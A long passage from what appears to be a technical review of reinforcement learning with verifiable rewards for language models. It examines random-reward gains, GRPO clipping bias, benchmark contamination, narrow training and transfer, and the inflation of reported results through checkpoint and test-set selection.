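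These results don't show whether the model recovers its reasoning or its memory when it gets used to the template. The template reduced correct answers on partial problems from 53.6% to 20.2%, a sharper drop than on complete problems. It could have done this mainly by interfering with recall, or by making the model treat the fragment as a finished question instead of text to continue.

### How clipping can favor the likeliest answers

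Without clipping, the updates from a random reward cancel out on average, because the coin flip gives each token in an answer a positive advantage as often as an equally large negative one.

Clipping can upset this balance because training uses each batch of answers more than once. Shao and colleagues made eight updates per batch. From the second update on, a token's ratio ρ of new to old probability may no longer be 1. Suppose earlier updates have pushed it above 1.2. If the token's advantage is positive, clipping removes the upward push. If the advantage is negative, the downward push remains. The average push is therefore downward. Below 0.8 the reverse happens, and the average push is upward:

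$$\text{average push}\ \propto\ \begin{cases}+\mu & \rho<0.8\\ 0 & 0.8\le\rho\le1.2\\ -\mu & \rho>1.2\end{cases}$$

Here μ is a positive number that depends on the typical size of the advantages. So far the effect is symmetric and only keeps tokens near their old probabilities. It becomes asymmetric because no probability can exceed 1. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before the downward push began, so it can only get the upward push, which happens if it falls below 0.68. A token with a probability of 0.02 gets the downward push as soon as it passes 0.024. With these settings, no token that starts above 1/1.2, or about 83%, can get the downward push. Over many updates, the model should drift toward whatever it was already likely to write.

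Whether this drift helps depends on what the model was already likely to write. If it usually starts its answers with code and code usually works, it will use code more often and score better. Wu and colleagues apply the same reasoning to memorized answers. On MATH-500, the numbers in the model's final answers already have high probabilities before training, so a drift toward likely tokens would make recall more reliable. The training problems were different from the test problems, so the model must be carrying over a general tendency to choose the most likely continuation. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6 before either push begins, and gets little help.

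Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated the bias with a non-language problem in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses between two options with the same average reward. GRPO came to favor the option it had been more likely to choose at the start. REINFORCE, the basic method these algorithms descend from, did not. This problem involves no memorized answers or reasoning habits, so the bias must come from the algorithm.

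When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with random rewards, its score stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that stay close to the true gradient, the direction that improves the average reward. With GRPO, the score rose on one seed and fell on another. A bias in the algorithm can therefore change a score considerably, but it doesn't guarantee an improvement.

### The challenge to the clipping explanation

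Shao and colleagues tested the clipping explanation by switching clipping off. Random rewards added about 21 points with clipping but produced no reliable gain without it, although some runs without clipping improved a lot. In the 2025 version of their paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In the 2026 revision, they proposed clipping as the explanation and warned that such gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

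In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and got nearly the opposite result. Their unclipped runs often improved, and some of their clipped runs got worse. They did confirm that the model's outputs become less varied with clipping and more varied without it. But scores could rise in both cases, so a gain doesn't require the model to drift toward likely answers.

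They also argue that the clipping effect is too small to matter. Clipping was active for at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the ordinary training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than it looks, because under random rewards the ordinary signal points in random directions and mostly cancels. Its total effect grows with the square root of the number of updates, while an effect that always points the same way grows in proportion to that number. If the clipping correction were one-seventeenth as large but always pointed the same way, its total effect would match that of the ordinary signal after 17², or about 290, updates. Shao and colleagues' runs had about 2,400. But 17 is only a lower limit, so matching it could take many more updates. The unclipped runs that improved are better evidence against the clipping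 explanation.

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both saw some unclipped runs improve, and they differ mainly on how often this happens. The outcomes vary too much to estimate that rate from a handful of runs.

Chen and colleagues propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do them less damage. Suppose c of the G answers in a group are correct. With accurate rewards, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the correct answers' advantages add up to c(1 − c/G), which is 3 for twelve correct answers out of sixteen. The average loss from random rewards is

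$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]=\frac{c(G-c)}{G}$$

which is also 3. The loss always equals the whole signal, so on average random rewards favor correct answers by exactly zero, however strong the model is. The variance is smaller when most answers are correct, which may explain why strong models train more smoothly, but it doesn't explain why their scores would rise.

Chen and colleagues' experiments are also meant to show that contamination can't be the full explanation. A Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training with random rewards and no clipping, before the run became unstable. This shows that Qwen models aren't the only ones that benefit, but memory could still explain the gain, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and R1. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B,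 which may also be contaminated, did not gain much in their runs, so contamination may not be enough to produce a large gain.

### Testing the memory explanation on new problems

Wu and colleagues built a test that no model could have memorized. RandomCalculation consists of randomly generated arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 with fractions, squares and cubes of such numbers. One of the five-step problems is

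$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

with the answer 8586.00036544592. The model almost never gets every decimal right, so an all-or-nothing reward would rarely give it anything to learn from. Wu and colleagues used partial credit instead:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

where a is the model's answer, b is the correct one and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, and an answer of 8500 earns about 0.495.

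Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300 others, once with five-step problems and once with ten-step problems. With accurate rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually beat the best of sixteen attempts by the untrained model. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Rewarding inaccurate answers quickly ruined the model's performance. Spurious rewards brought some small gains on the five-step problems, which they attribute to the model learning the format, but these gains faded on the ten-step problems.

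This is good evidence that accurate rewards can teach the model something that random rewards cannot. Wu and colleagues also conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from contamination, because otherwise random rewards should have helped a strong model on arithmetic too. But the experiment changed the skill being tested as well as removing contamination. Long decimal arithmetic differs from competition mathematics, and the model may have no underused habit that would help with it. If so, random rewards would also fail under Shao and colleagues' explanation. AIME 2025 is a closer match to the original experiment because it tests competition problems after the same training. The spurious gains mostly disappeared there, as the memory explanation predicts, although a harder test would also leave less room for a useful habit to raise scores.

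Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside the model for signs that it was recalling answers. They measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to the model. During training with incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 problems became more predictable to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the full text of problem and answer became less predictable. For Llama and OLMo, both became less predictable. Yan and colleagues interpret the Qwen result as a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer.

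They then traced the shortcut to layers 18 to 20. Restoring these layers' main processing blocks to their state before training lowered accuracy on "leaked" MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on other questions barely changed. But they had labelled questions as leaked if the model got them wrong before training and right afterwards. Undoing part of the training should lower accuracy most on such questions, whether the model had learned to recall or to reason. The label also seems unstable, since in this experiment the model answered 78% of these questions correctly even before training.

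Yan and colleagues treat Minerva Math as contaminated because scores on it changed so much, and restoring the same layers lowered accuracy on its leaked questions from 88% to 72%. But in Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen completed only 0.4% of Minerva problems exactly. Either Qwen memorized these problems without their exact wording, or the layers do something besides recall.

Yan and colleagues avoided part of this problem with a more selective experiment. They trained a detector for recall and weakened the suspected neurons only when it flagged a question. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly learned to answer, and none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. The intervention removed 19 of the 128 new successes, which supports the view that some of the gain depends on recall, but the other 109 remained.

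### Gains without leaked answers

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested random rewards on newly generated arithmetic word problems. They used several saved versions of OLMo 2, including one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more carefully selected and task-focused text.

Random rewards raised the later version's score by an average of 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Leaked answers can't explain this gain, because the problems were new. Most of it came from four of the eight runs, which each reached 59% or more. Across twelve versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average. Correct rewards were far more dependable, raising the earlier version's score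 from 2.5% to between 61.5% and 90.5% in every run.

In another experiment, both versions trained on the same saved answers with the same random rewards. With answers written by the later version, the later version gained 13.7 points on average over sixteen runs and the earlier one gained 2.9. With answers written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points and the earlier one 0.6. Answer quality can't explain the difference between the two versions, so part of it must come from the models themselves. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation, which depends on how many of the answers are correct.

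Mao and colleagues even replaced the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, one version of the model improved from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% on real problems. When they removed the instruction as well, its score never rose above 23%. The random tokens contained no mathematics to learn from, so training must have made the model better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues suggest that it may only have become more reliable at producing answers.

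Random rewards can therefore raise scores without recall, but recall may still explain part of Qwen's results on MATH-500. Qwen can complete over half of that test's problems from memory, and an OLMo experiment on new problems can't show how much this helped. The most plausible explanation is that training with random rewards sometimes brings out abilities the model wasn't using, and that recall is one of them on a contaminated test.

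### When one algorithm recalls better than another

If two algorithms start from the same contaminated model, it might seem that contamination cancels out of the comparison. It cancels only if both trained models recall equally well. Let m be the share of test problems that the base model has memorized. The algorithmic gain on the whole test is then

$$D=m\,D_{\text{seen}}+(1-m)\,D_{\text{new}}$$

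where $D_{\text{seen}}$ is the gain on memorized problems and $D_{\text{new}}$ the gain on the rest. If half the problems are memorized, an algorithm that gains 4 points on those and nothing on the others shows a gain of 2 points. The gain could appear with every training seed and still be worthless to anyone with a new problem.

Algorithms could plausibly differ in this way, because many change how strongly training favors likely answers. DAPO's higher clipping limit, for example, exempts tokens from the downward push when their probability is above 78%, rather than 83%. If such a change makes a model choose its most likely continuation more often, it could raise the score on memorized problems without improving the model's mathematical ability. None of these experiments measured how much this effect contributed to any published algorithmic gain, and the dispute over clipping makes its size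 hard to predict.

Contamination can also hide a real improvement, because problems that both models recall do nothing to separate them.

Researchers can use the partial-prompt test to check an existing comparison for this problem. They can divide MATH-500 into the roughly 273 problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B completes exactly and the 227 that it doesn't, then calculate the algorithmic gain on each part. A gain that appears only in the first part would be suspicious. The split is imperfect, because the model may have memorized an answer but not the problem's exact wording, and well-known problems may also be easier. Testing on newly written problems is more reliable.

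Shao and colleagues recommend random rewards as an additional baseline for methods that claim to train a model without correct answers, such as those that reward the model's confidence. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the default template, a method that adds 20 points to the MATH-500 score has not yet outperformed random rewards.

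## Narrow training tasks and the choice of base model

A model can do well on problems it has never seen and still have learned little beyond that kind of problem. In mathematics, the training and test problems usually come from the same competitions. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) built a training set from three popular collections, which include past problems from contests such as AIME and AMC. The collections overlapped, and removing duplicates eliminated 27.2% of the problems.

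Training and the benchmark usually share an answer format and a checker as well. Training can therefore teach habits that raise scores on such tests, such as boxing the answer, finishing before the length limit and trying techniques common in competition problems. A model trained on DAPO's 17,000 problems, whose answers are all integers, might learn to redo any solution that ends in a fraction. That habit would help on AIME, even if no test problem had leaked into the training data, but it would hurt on most other tasks.

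### Training on the test itself

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined such tests by deliberately training on them. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another copy on its test problems, then scored both on the test. Their Oracle Performance Gap is the difference between the two scores, as a share of the test-trained model's score:

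$$\text{OPG}=\frac{P_{\text{test-trained}}-P_{\text{train-trained}}}{P_{\text{test-trained}}}$$

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent. HeadQA consists of questions from Spanish medical exams, and DeepScaleR contains about 40,000 problems, mainly from competitions. The supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used worked solutions to the training problems.

| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO on training problems | GRPO on test problems | SFT on training problems | SFT on test problems |
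|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | 42.0 | 64.2 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 75.4 | 79.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 23.5 | 36.8 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 35.5 | 52.2 |

For reinforcement learning, the gap ranged from −0.8% to 1.1% across these benchmarks and two model sizes. It was also small with DAPO, with a Llama model and on three tests outside mathematics. For supervised training, it ranged from 5% to 36%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't reliably distinguish further progress in reinforcement learning.

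That doesn't follow from the gap alone, because perfect generalization would also produce a gap near zero. If training taught skills that worked equally well on new problems of the same kind, practicing on the test problems would give no advantage.

The test-trained model's score isn't an upper limit either. After five passes through the MATH test problems, the model still got 26% of them wrong. Reinforcement learning can't reinforce a correct answer that the model never produces. With five attempts per problem on each pass, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has a 78% chance of staying unsolved in all 25 attempts. A better algorithm could score well above 74% on the benchmark.

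The supervised results are a poor basis for comparison because the fine-tuning damaged the models, and the large gaps mostly reflect that damage. Of the eight supervised models trained on test problems (four benchmarks, two sizes), five scored lower on those problems than before training. Two others, both on HeadQA, scored the same as before training to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

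A near-zero gap supports the narrower conclusion that the training and test problems are interchangeable. The test therefore measures skill at that kind of problem, and finding out how far the skill extends requires different problems.

### Shifted, harder and counterfactual problems

Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore ran three stress tests. In one, they mapped 44,785 problems with a program that places similar texts close together. They trained on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster, divided the rest into fifths by distance from those 2,000, and drew 80 test problems from each fifth. The table shows the gain over the original model, in points.

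| Model | Closest fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

The downward trend is fairly convincing, since five unrelated numbers would fall in descending order only once in 120 tries. The losses at the far end are much less certain, because on 80 problems 2.50 points is two problems and 3.75 is three, and differences that small could easily be chance. The benefit fades as problems become less like the training set, but the experiment doesn't establish that training made the models worse at distant ones. The farthest problems may also differ in difficulty, because the map reflects only wording and topic.

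Chen, Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels of difficulty, and trained a separate model on each level. On level 5, the hardest, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on that level scored 64.0%, while the models trained on other levels averaged 54.9%. Averaged over all levels, the five models scored between 78.6% and 80.1%, so the nine-point gap on the hardest problems was not visible in the overall averages.

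However, the level-5 model scored 64.0% on the same problems it was trained on. In a second experiment with new level-5 problems, the model trained on that level scored 52.5% and the others averaged 50.6%. Most of the nine points seem to come from training on those particular problems, an advantage that the near-zero Oracle Performance Gap appeared to rule out.

The smaller model's results are better evidence that the difficulty of the training problems matters. It solved 22.5% of the new level-5 problems before training, 32.5% after training on level 1 and 47.5% after training on level 5. These scores are all multiples of 2.5 points, which implies about 40 problems per level. The team also chose each checkpoint by its overall score on this same test.

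For the counterfactual test, Gemini rewrote problems to include a made-up rule. In one problem, addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, and the task is to evaluate (3x − 2)/(x − 2) at x = 0. Under the new rule the numerator is 3 × (0 − 2) = −6 and the answer is 3, but the model used the ordinary rule and answered 1. After reinforcement learning on MATH, the larger model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on the rewritten ones. The smaller model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

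Faulty rewriting can't explain drops of this size. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95% solvable and 93% unambiguous. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues didn't report the original models' scores on these problems, so we can't tell whether reinforcement learning made the models more rigid, less rigid or neither. Of the three tests, the shifted problems give the best evidence of narrow training because they include a comparison with the original models.

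### Giving every model the same practice

Another way to look for narrow fitting is to give all the models the same practice before scoring them. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) first trained each model on a single solved example. They then trained it on the test questions without the answer key, rewarding whichever answer the model gave most often. In a check on MATH-500, models did almost as well on a half of the test they hadn't practiced on.

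They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to models that other teams had built on it, including LIMR, LUFFY and ReLIFT. In published scores, these models beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After the practice, the difference almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of them. DeepSeek's R1 distillation, which was trained on a much stronger model's solutions, kept its lead.

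Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. That conclusion is too strong, because the practice is itself reinforcement learning, so the base model that catches up is no longer untrained. A model that has already had such training may also gain less from more of it. The result is stronger evidence against claims that one recipe is better than another. If a base model can match most of the trained models by practicing on questions without being given the answers, those models probably learned much the same thing from their different recipes.

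### When a single example is enough

Very little training can produce a large gain if the model can already do most of the task. In the clearest case, the experiment by Wang and colleagues, training on one problem improved a Qwen model as much as training on the full set. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether this and two other surprising findings hold more widely. The other two are that inaccurate rewards can work and that training can succeed with negative samples only, by penalizing wrong answers without reinforcing correct ones.

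Their hypothesis is that all three depend on how well the base model fits the task, which they measure by its Pass@k before training. If c of n sampled answers to a problem are correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n are all wrong. A model with 4 correct answers out of 16 has an estimated Pass@8 of 96% on that problem.

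They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DAPO on mathematics and logic puzzles. By their measure, Qwen is well suited to competition mathematics, but Llama is not. Both are suited to Operation, part of the reasoning benchmark KOR-Bench, and neither is suited to SynLogic, a set of 35 types of puzzle.

| Training | Qwen, MATH-500 (strong fit) | Llama, Operation (strong fit) | Qwen, SynLogic (weak fit) | Llama, MATH-500 (weak fit) | Llama, SynLogic (weak fit) |
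|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 60.4 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Full data, correct rewards | 71.0 | 76.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Random rewards | 57.5 | 69.2 | 10.2 | 26.8 | 0.0 |
| Rewards for incorrect answers | 57.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 26.4 | 0.8 |
| One selected example | 65.2 | 69.2 | 0.8 | 30.3 | 0.8 |
| Negative samples only | 68.7 | 67.2 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |
| Positive samples only | 70.3 | 69.2 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |

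The pattern mostly supports the hypothesis. The shortcuts work in the two columns with a strong fit and mostly fail in the others, while correct rewards on the full data improved both models on every test. Negative samples should work better when the fit is strong, because penalizing a wrong answer shifts probability to the model's other answers, which helps if many of those are right. If the model almost never solves a puzzle, the penalty just shifts probability from one wrong answer to another.

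There are exceptions. Negative samples alone gave Llama 4.4 of the 6.1 points it could gain on MATH-500, and random rewards raised Qwen's SynLogic score by 8.7 points. The paper also sets no numerical cutoff for a strong fit. Formatting may explain part of the contrast between the models, because this Llama model had already learned to follow instructions and the Qwen model had not. Comparing Qwen on mathematics with Qwen on puzzles avoids that problem.

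The particular example matters less than one might expect. The selected problem asks how many positive divisors 9,240 and 13,860 have in common, and training on it brought Qwen to 65.2% on MATH-500. One randomly chosen problem brought it to 58.7% and two brought it to 63.0%. For the puzzles, Wu, Wang and colleagues also tried a word-sorting task that Qwen solved in 5 of 16 attempts. Training on it improved the model at other puzzles of the same type but not at different types. (*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports broader transfer, in which a single well-chosen math problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology.)

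Qwen never solved the puzzle that the selection procedure chose for the logic experiments, so its reward stayed at zero for all 300 steps and its SynLogic score didn't improve. Yet this run's listed score on Operation is 42 points higher than the untrained model's 27.2%. This casts doubt on some of the other numbers, because the untrained score may be too low for a reason unrelated to learning, such as a difference in evaluation settings.

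This matters because Operation is central to the paper's argument that a strong fit doesn't require contamination. Neither model could complete any Operation problem from partial text, but random rewards raised Qwen's score on Operation from 27.2% to 53.6%. If the starting score is wrong, the size of that gain is wrong too. Mao and colleagues' experiments with newly generated problems are better evidence for the same conclusion.

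### What carries over from mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found good evidence that training on competition problems can raise scores in other subjects, which would not happen if it taught only competition habits. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on only mathematics and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on a stronger model's solutions to the same problems.

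| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Tests with little reasoning (average of four) | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

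The gains in science and programming are substantial. The size of the overall effect depends heavily on ACPBench, however. Huan and colleagues summarize transfer with an index that divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics:

$$\text{TI}_{\text{other}}=\frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}\times100$$

A relative gain is the improvement divided by the starting score, so the improvement on ACPBench, which starts at 10.7%, counts as a gain of more than 500%. The scores in the table give an index of about 84 for reinforcement learning (the paper reports 79.6). Without ACPBench, the index is 15. A base model that scores this low on one test may be getting the answer format wrong, and learning to give a clear final answer would then look like a large improvement in planning.

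The outcome also depends on the base model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B on math problems from Huan and colleagues' dataset. Both models improved in mathematics, but on many other tasks one model's score rose while the other's fell. The team suggests that training mostly changes which strategies a model prefers. On 240 questions, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. A preference learned in mathematics helps on tasks where the same strategy works and hurts on others, and different models begin with different preferences.

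The effect of narrow training also depends on which subject is tested. Cheng, Hao and colleagues created Guru, a training set covering mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, program simulation and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 examples from one subject at a time. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved noticeably whichever subject the model had trained on, while scores in the other three improved mainly when the model had trained on the same subject. The team argues that pretraining covers the first three subjects much more thoroughly, so reinforcement learning only has to bring out what the model already knows. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports a similar split for Qwen3-4B-Base, whose MATH-500 score rose with training on any of four subjects, while its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly with training on the matching subject.

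Training on conversation can improve MATH-500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics. *Where and What to Reward?* trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base either on 5,000 competition problems graded by an answer checker or on 5,000 chat prompts scored by a reward model. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics.

| Test | Before training | Math problems, answer checker | Chat prompts, reward model |
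|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2024–2026 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

Math training transferred well to programming and partly to conversation, so it taught more than a narrow skill. Better formatting explains little of the MATH-500 gain, since only 1.8% of responses before training had correct reasoning but a badly formatted answer. But training on chat prompts added 7.6 points to MATH-500 and training on math problems added 8.2, so most of that gain doesn't depend on math training. The same recipes had a different effect on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, changing its MATH-500 score by between −1.0 and +4.2 points.

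Training on puzzles can even improve performance on hard mathematics. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. Its Pass@32 on a set of difficult olympiad problems rose from 16% to 36%, though 7 points of that gain came from the supervised stage rather than reinforcement learning.

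Other experiments found that specializing in one domain can lower scores in others. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tracked a model during training on mathematics and found that its math gains grew while its scores elsewhere stayed slightly below where they started. In the Guru study, restricting the math training set to harder problems raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 15.8% to 21.7%, but lowered its score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 82.3% to 73.1%. That is a loss of about 15 of HumanEval's 164 problems, too many to dismiss as sampling noise, although each version was trained only once. Testing only mathematics would have shown a 5.9-point improvement and missed the drop in programming.

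### What one model and one subject can establish

These experiments mostly compare training data and rewards, but the same dependence can affect a comparison of algorithms. Wu, Wang and colleagues compared training on only positive samples with training on only negative samples, which are two ways of computing the update from the same rollouts. On MATH-500 with Qwen, training on positive samples scored 1.6 points higher, a difference too small to tell from luck with one run of each. With Llama, it scored 1.2 points lower. On SynLogic, it scored 23.3 points higher with Qwen and 13.0 points higher with Llama.

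On puzzles, the choice of algorithm determined whether the models learned much at all, but testing only Qwen on MATH-500 would have suggested that it hardly matters. A familiar benchmark can therefore hide a large algorithmic gain as well as exaggerate a small one.

An algorithm's benefit often varies for a mechanical reason. For example, DAPO replaces groups of answers that are all correct or all wrong, and the number of these groups depends on how often the base model solves the training problems. When Wu, Wang and colleagues began training on SynLogic, some batches contained no usable groups. A method for handling all-correct or all-wrong groups can help much more there than on problems that the model solves half the time.

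A careful experiment with one base model and one subject can show that an algorithm helps that model on that kind of problem. This is useful to anyone with the same model and purpose, and it may be all that a paper claims. Running more training seeds makes the result more certain but not more general. To support a claim that the algorithm is better for training language models in general, researchers need to test at least a second model family and a second subject, preferably one in which the base model starts out weak. Wu and colleagues, who documented the contamination of Qwen models, also recommend testing several model series. Two models and two subjects give only four combinations, but if the algorithm helps in some and hurts in others, that is already evidence against the general claim.

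## Choosing the best result after looking at the test

Testing more models and settings strengthens a claim only if the team reports everything it tried. Suppose a team trains ten versions of a new algorithm, scores each on AIME and publishes the best. It will probably report a gain even if all ten are only as good as the baseline. This is test-set reuse: choosing a method, setting or checkpoint by its scores on a test, then reporting the winner's score on the same test. This isn't necessarily dishonest. Developers are supposed to keep what works best, and the only mistake is reporting the same scores they used to choose it.

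### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Let m equally good versions have scores that vary around the same mean μ with a standard deviation of s. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the best of them averages

$$\mu+e_m s,\qquad e_m=\int x\,m\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{m-1}\,dx$$

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the chance of a value below x. Inside the integral, one version lands at x and the other m − 1 land below it.

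| Versions tried (m) | $e_m$ | Average luck in the best score if s = 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 |

Suppose a new method is no better than the baseline, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will then score about 3 points above the method's average, on average, by chance alone. If the team trained the baseline only once, the best of the ten will beat it ten times out of eleven, because each of the eleven runs is equally likely to come first. If the team also trained the baseline ten times and reported its best run, the average gain would be zero, so the bias in a comparison comes mainly from unequal numbers of attempts.

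In practice some versions really are better than others. Let σ be the standard deviation of their true averages. The winner's expected lead over the average version is then

$$e_m\sqrt{\sigma^2+s^2},\qquad\text{of which the share}\ \frac{s^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}\ \text{is luck}$$

If σ is 1 point and s is 2, the best of ten versions leads the average by about 3.4 points, but only 0.7 points of that lead are real, so the reported lead is about five times the real one. Picking the winner was still sensible, since it is better on average than a version picked at random.

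Scoring the winner on a held-out test removes the luck that came from the test problems and the sampled answers, but not the luck of the training run, which researchers can detect only by doing more runs.

### Checkpoints, settings and tests

Checkpoints are the easiest thing to choose among, because a single training run produces dozens of them. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of this selection in RLVR. It compares four rules, two new and two baselines, for deciding where in a solution the model should branch and try other continuations during training. The researchers scored each run every 20 steps on three mathematics tests, including AIME 2026, and reported the checkpoint with the best average on those same tests. A run of 680 steps gave them up to 34 checkpoints to choose from.

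Choosing the checkpoint with the best test score, rather than stopping at a fixed training budget, raised the baselines' scores by 1.98 points and the new method's by 1.71. Because these increases were similar, the typical algorithmic gain hardly changed, but some comparisons with margins below one point reversed. If the researchers had used the best checkpoint only for their own method, its gain would have been 1.7 points larger.

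In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) measured how much of this improvement is real for models that learn from written solutions. They took 75 finished training runs and repeatedly split the test questions into random halves, choosing the best checkpoint on one half and scoring it on both. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on the half used for choosing but by only 0.05 on the other half, so almost all of the gain came from choosing and scoring on the same questions. Choosing on separate validation questions didn't help much either. In 60 mathematics runs, choosing by accuracy on about 300 such questions beat keeping the last checkpoint by 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.35.

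A reinforcement learning run can deteriorate late in training, and when it does, an earlier checkpoint is better than the last one. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents for command-line work, allows for this by choosing each method's checkpoint on separate validation tasks and using the benchmark only to score the chosen checkpoints. *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the last checkpoint, after 21,140 steps, for three training seeds of each reinforcement learning method.

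Researchers can also choose a method's settings by their test scores. One of the new branching rules in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* interrupts the model, prompts it for its final answer and reads the first token of the reply. With OLMo-3-7B, this version averaged 23.3% on the three tests. Reading two tokens gave 22.8% and reading four gave 26.8%. The four-token version would have raised the lead over one of the baselines from 3.8 to 7.3 points, but the researchers tried it after the main comparison and kept the original result. That was wise, since the dip at two tokens suggests that some of the differences are noise.

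Prompt templates and sampling temperatures give researchers even more room to choose a favorable result, because either can change a score by 15 points or more. Researchers can also choose which benchmarks to report. If a new method is compared with an equally good one on six benchmarks with independent results, it will come out ahead on at least three of them 66% of the time. A team that reported only those three would appear to have won on every benchmark.

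No published study appears to have counted how often RLVR researchers choose checkpoints or variants based on the same scores they report.

### Results that nobody publishes

Selection also happens between teams. Suppose twenty teams each invent an algorithm that is exactly as good as the baseline, and each trains one model with its algorithm and one with the baseline. If s is again 2 points, the measured gains have a standard deviation of 2√2, or 2.8 points. If teams write a paper only when they see a gain of at least 3 points, about three of the twenty will write one, and their average measured gain will be 4.5 points.

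All of these teams ran a fair experiment and reported it accurately. Readers couldn't detect the problem from the three papers, because nobody else has seen the seventeen experiments that count against them. Another team could detect it by repeating the training, since the expected gain in a repetition is zero.

The size of this effect in RLVR research is unknown. *train test split* (2025), a researcher's blog, argues that unpublished negative results probably inflate benchmark scores more than its simulation of repeated testing suggests. Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* describes similar publication pressures in scientific fields that use machine learning.

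### Why a test wears out faster when its scores guide the next attempt

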